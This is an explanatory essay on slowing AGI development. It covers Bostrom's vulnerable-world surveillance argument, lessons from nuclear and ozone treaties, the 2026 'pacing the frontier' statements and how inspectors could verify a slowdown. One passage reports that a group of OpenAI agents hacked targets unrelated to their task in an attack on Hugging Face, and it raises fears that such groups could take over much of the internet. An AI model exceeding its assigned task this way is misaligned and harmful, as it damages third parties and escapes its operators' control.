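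The closest thing to a systematic test of judgments of harm is a study of false alarms. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real. Only four clearly fit that description. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists still hadn't settled the matter. This suggests that people who take a warning seriously are seldom simply mistaken. But the study began with warnings, so it doesn't cover technologies that nobody warned about, such as CFCs in 1928.

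Nielsen would like historians to survey which technologies had surprising effects, good or bad. A useful survey would take every technology that experts called protective or dangerous in some past year and compare those labels with what happened. Until somebody does this, nobody can say whether experts are right 55% of the time or 90%. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good, steering would be harmful at 55% accuracy and worthwhile at 90%.

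## Would waiting bring better coordination?

Even if people can't tell in advance which ball is black, they could be safe if they could stop anyone from using it. Bostrom thinks this would take two abilities that today's semi-anarchic world lacks: almost perfect preventive policing within countries, and global governance strong enough to make rival countries cooperate. The case for delaying AGI assumes that the world can develop these abilities at least partly, and that somebody can enforce the delay in the meantime.

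### What full protection would take

The two abilities deal with different dangers. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, policing within each country might be enough. If two countries could each destroy the other by striking first, policing wouldn't help, because the governments would be the danger. It could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax and conscript.

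Some dangers call for both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, one country that failed to monitor its laboratories would endanger everyone, even if its reason was respect for its citizens' privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and forwards anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and people and machines monitor the officers for abuse. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It might even save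 money by preventing ordinary crime.

The system would have to be almost perfect against the worst technologies. Suppose that the apocalyptic residual has 8,000 members, the low end of Bostrom's guess, and that each makes one attempt. If the police stop 99.9% of them, eight succeed. Civilization could survive the ruin of eight cities, but it might not survive eight pandemics that each killed billions. If a single success would end civilization, the police would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the chance of that below 1%.

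Bostrom says that his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and that he doesn't judge the overall balance in the paper. He doesn't recommend building the panopticon. Critics have often read the vignette as a proposal, which is an easy mistake because he writes in the paper's summary that a general ability to handle such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In practice, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain biology laboratories.

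### The danger of tyranny

A government that could stop every terrorist could also use that power against its opponents. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people with a terrible ideology might come to control a world government and never let anyone try an alternative.

Critics add that nobody has a reliable way of taking such powers back. A government with total surveillance has reasons to keep it, whatever the reason it was introduced, and could stay rich and powerful without trying to prevent pandemics. Governments also often fail to use the powers they already have for the general good. For example, economists have criticized farm subsidies for centuries, and almost every country still pays them.

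Some critics also argue that surveillance is unnecessary because better vaccines or protective equipment could protect people from an engineered pathogen. This doesn't refute Bostrom, since a technology is a Type-1 black ball only if such defenses fail. But nobody knows in advance whether they will fail, so the possibility that they will work is a reason not to build the panopticon as a precaution.

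Repression might also create more of the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković would rather weaken totalitarian movements and map the possible technologies, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn.

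A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and repression would have to increase the number of attempts enormously to make surveillance useless. If policing stopped 99% of attempts, repression would have to multiply them by 100 to cancel the benefit. But a much smaller increase could defeat a system that has to stop almost every attempt. If repression doubled the number of attempts, the police would have to halve the share they miss to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

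Bostrom's best reply is that a government might build the system anyway, in a panic, after the first few cities had been destroyed. A more careful project, started in calmer times, could reduce the risk of tyranny. Its designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and could leave most of its powers switched off. He quotes a warning that even a system on standby would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thinks some additional risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

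Whether surveillance is worth accepting depends on how permanent each disaster would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance cuts the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but adds a 3% chance of permanent world dictatorship. It would prevent more disasters than it caused. However, people might recover from devastation in Bostrom's sense, while a permanent dictatorship would probably count as an existential catastrophe. If only one case of devastation in five did permanent damage, surveillance would remove 1.6 percentage points of existential risk and add 3. Bostrom's low threshold for devastation therefore makes the case for surveillance look stronger than it would if he counted only permanent losses.

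### What past agreements show

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a danger was obvious and then cooperate. They would need time to persuade each other, negotiate and set up institutions, but a vulnerability might leave them only days. By the time one reluctant country was ready to join, another might have changed its mind.

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons supports this pessimism. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm before inspections began, and wanted to keep its own veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet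 Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A small number of builders isn't enough for an agreement. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, yet the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on who should take the first risk. The Baruch Plan made this harder by asking for nearly everything at once, whereas later negotiators started with smaller steps.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the great success of international coordination. Every UN member has joined it, and countries have phased out nearly all production of CFCs. But countries had unusually strong incentives to cooperate. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, and that the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion even if no other country cut its emissions. Companies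 could also make substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018, scientists reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than it should. They later traced much of the extra CFC to eastern China, and emissions dropped after the Chinese government acted. A secret AI training run would leave no such trace in the air for other countries to detect.

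Nuclear arms control falls between these two cases. According to Bostrom, eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars as well as reducing a danger that both superpowers recognized, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The world's total has still fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to around 12,000. The main treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for years, then ended:

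| Treaty | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, on missile defenses | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty, on medium-range missiles | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, on long-range weapons | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| New START, on long-range weapons | 2011–2026 | It expired; Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 |

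New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready, which suggests that cooperation doesn't steadily improve. Still, each of the four treaties lasted at least 15 years, longer than the decade that Plan A would need. But the superpowers didn't agree on their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. The treaties also allowed each side to keep thousands of weapons, while an agreement on superintelligence might fail if one country built a single system.

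Knowledge of how to run an agreement does seem to accumulate. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions largely because the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Under the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

Governments' willingness to agree rises and falls. Several of the most ambitious arms agreements date from the decade around the end of the Cold War, and some of them collapsed when relations got worse. The history therefore only partly supports the premise that coordination improves with time. Governments can use the time to develop better inspection methods, but they can't count on better relations.

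Opportunities for coordination may also be short. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that relations between the main rivals become good enough for a serious agreement. The chance that this happens at least once is 14% in three years and 40% in ten. A longer wait helps, but only if someone has a draft agreement and working inspection methods ready before the opportunity passes.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

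In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the danger that AI would soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that automation. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together didn't yet exist.

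In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei gave two reasons for this change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

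Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models are far more useful to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late, though Amodei wants companies to keep training models while they slow down. The plan has three steps:

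- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outside experts lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
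- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX were among those who responded favorably. However, endorsing a slower pace is much easier than committing to one, and a company can endorse it while waiting for its rivals to slow down first.

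In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead if the company helped write the terms. This is a good reason for governments to set the terms, but it doesn't make the warning about the race false.

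World leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly later that month. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, came out the same week. On September 21, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On September 23, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, urged the Security Council to support international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

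Aguirre welcomed these calls but wanted governments to do more, including licensing AI companies and barring them from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements. Countries that don't build frontier AI could bar companies without American or Chinese consent. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly. But a group of 22 countries would need a large enough market for a company to care about losing it.

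The US government was more willing to deal with China directly. In September, during a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its Accord on Super Intelligence also supported measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Chinese officials have been more willing to publicly support global institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, but the proposal also aimed to spread the technology and didn't commit China to slowing down.

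By December, the clearest results were inside companies. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On November 30, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles, including independent audits and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. From then on, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

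These delays are short. Six weeks is less than a tenth of the 1.3-year pause that was optimal in one scenario of Bostrom's model. If each generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only about 8%. If AI cut the cycle to a month, the same wait would lengthen it by almost 50%, so the rule would matter more as progress sped up. But the rule alone would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

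On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. This resembles an adaptive speed limit, but someone would have to define and measure the gap between AI and people. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on a method.

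Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic for racing toward superintelligence to set a good example. If its example is not good enough, the company speeds up the race without making it safe. Anthropic's promises show that one company can accept some delay without waiting for the others, but they are weaker evidence that the others will follow.

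### How inspectors could check a slowdown

Governments that agreed to slow AI would need to know where the advanced chips were, what their owners were using them for, and whether researchers had found ways to do more with fewer of them. Locating the chips would be the easiest of these tasks, because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and looking for existing ones through sales records, power consumption, intelligence services, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

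Tracking only the new chips wouldn't be enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones. The danger from a secret project depends on how many chips it has, not on their share of the world's total. Using many detection methods helps. If five independent methods each have a 10% chance per year of finding a hidden data center, together they have a 41% chance of finding it within a year and a 79% chance within three.

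Once inspectors find the chips, a company could disclose how much computing power it uses for training, research and serving customers. Inspectors would check whether its records match what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first and later relying on tamper-resistant devices in the chips. Engineers haven't yet made such devices reliable, and an owner who could hide a chip could also refuse to update its software.

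Even with access, it can be hard to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which looks much like serving customers. Embedded evaluators could tell the two apart by talking to the staff and reading internal records. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But banks and their supervisors are normally under the same government, and it is hard to imagine American and Chinese companies giving that much access to evaluators from the other country.

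Research on algorithms is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to make important advances, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also require medium-sized training runs to use methods from an approved list. These measures would not reliably reveal an idea that a few people kept secret. A single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

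Better algorithms would also make the other checks harder. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a dangerous system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. In eight years it would take no more than 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

The number of chips needed to train dangerous systems also determines how much privacy people would have to give up. Monitoring large data centers and tens of thousands of researchers is far less intrusive than making eight billion people wear cameras. But if home computers became powerful enough to train such systems, governments would have to watch ordinary people much more closely. Governments could abuse even the more limited monitoring powers, but Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might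 end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world.

CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. That is plausible for a lasting halt. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles, and the amount of material needed for a bomb is fairly stable, whereas the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. A short slowdown is much easier to check, because a dangerous training run probably still needs a very large data center.

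### How waiting could make agreement harder

More countries and companies will probably become able to build AGI as chips spread and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also agreed to stop but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

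Suppose an agreement works only if every country able to build AGI signs, and each is independently 80% likely to do so. With two such countries, the chance of agreement is 64%. If waiting raises each country's likelihood of signing to 90% but also increases the number of countries able to build AGI, the chance of agreement becomes 73% with three countries and 59% with five. In this example, waiting helps as long as no more than four countries can build AGI by the end.

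Countries don't decide independently, though. Scher and colleagues expect most of the others to follow if the United States and China agree, because the two could offer security and access to AI, or impose sanctions. In that case, going from two capable countries to five matters much less. An increase in secret projects would matter more, because sanctions don't work on a project that nobody knows about.

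Waiting could also strengthen the rivalry between the two main powers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before Amodei's first essay on pacing, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China because AI could soon change the balance of power. Amodei's later plan keeps the export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety. These aims conflict, because a larger lead gives American companies more time to slow down safely but gives China less reason to sign an agreement that would make its disadvantage permanent.

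The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. If two rival governments believe this, each will see the other's offer to slow down as a trick. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the dangers cross a coalition's borders, since a pathogen designed with AI would threaten members and nonmembers alike. A coalition may be a useful beginning, but it isn't enough if a country outside it is close to building AGI.

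The United States might lose less by starting alone than the six-month estimate suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms, so slower progress in America would slow China as well. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Neither argument supports a long halt by one country, because Chinese companies can also make progress on their own.

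Waiting can improve the chances of agreement by making the danger more convincing. American physicists accepted secrecy in 1940, though some had resisted it a year earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind. But governments can't count on a warning that is frightening enough to persuade everyone and mild enough to survive. A frightening demonstration of what AI can do might also convince a government that it has to develop the technology first.

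Much of this is a case against postponing the negotiations, which is different from postponing AGI. If governments negotiate now, they have fewer developers to persuade, fewer hidden chips to find and probably no dangerous models to lock away. Governments lose those advantages if they let AI companies continue at full speed while waiting for better relations.

Governments can start preparing before they agree that a slowdown is necessary. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. For example, the two countries could test inspection methods on a few data centers that contain no important secrets. Neither would have to slow down or trust the other much. They would also learn which methods work while a dangerous project still needs so many chips that inspectors could find it.
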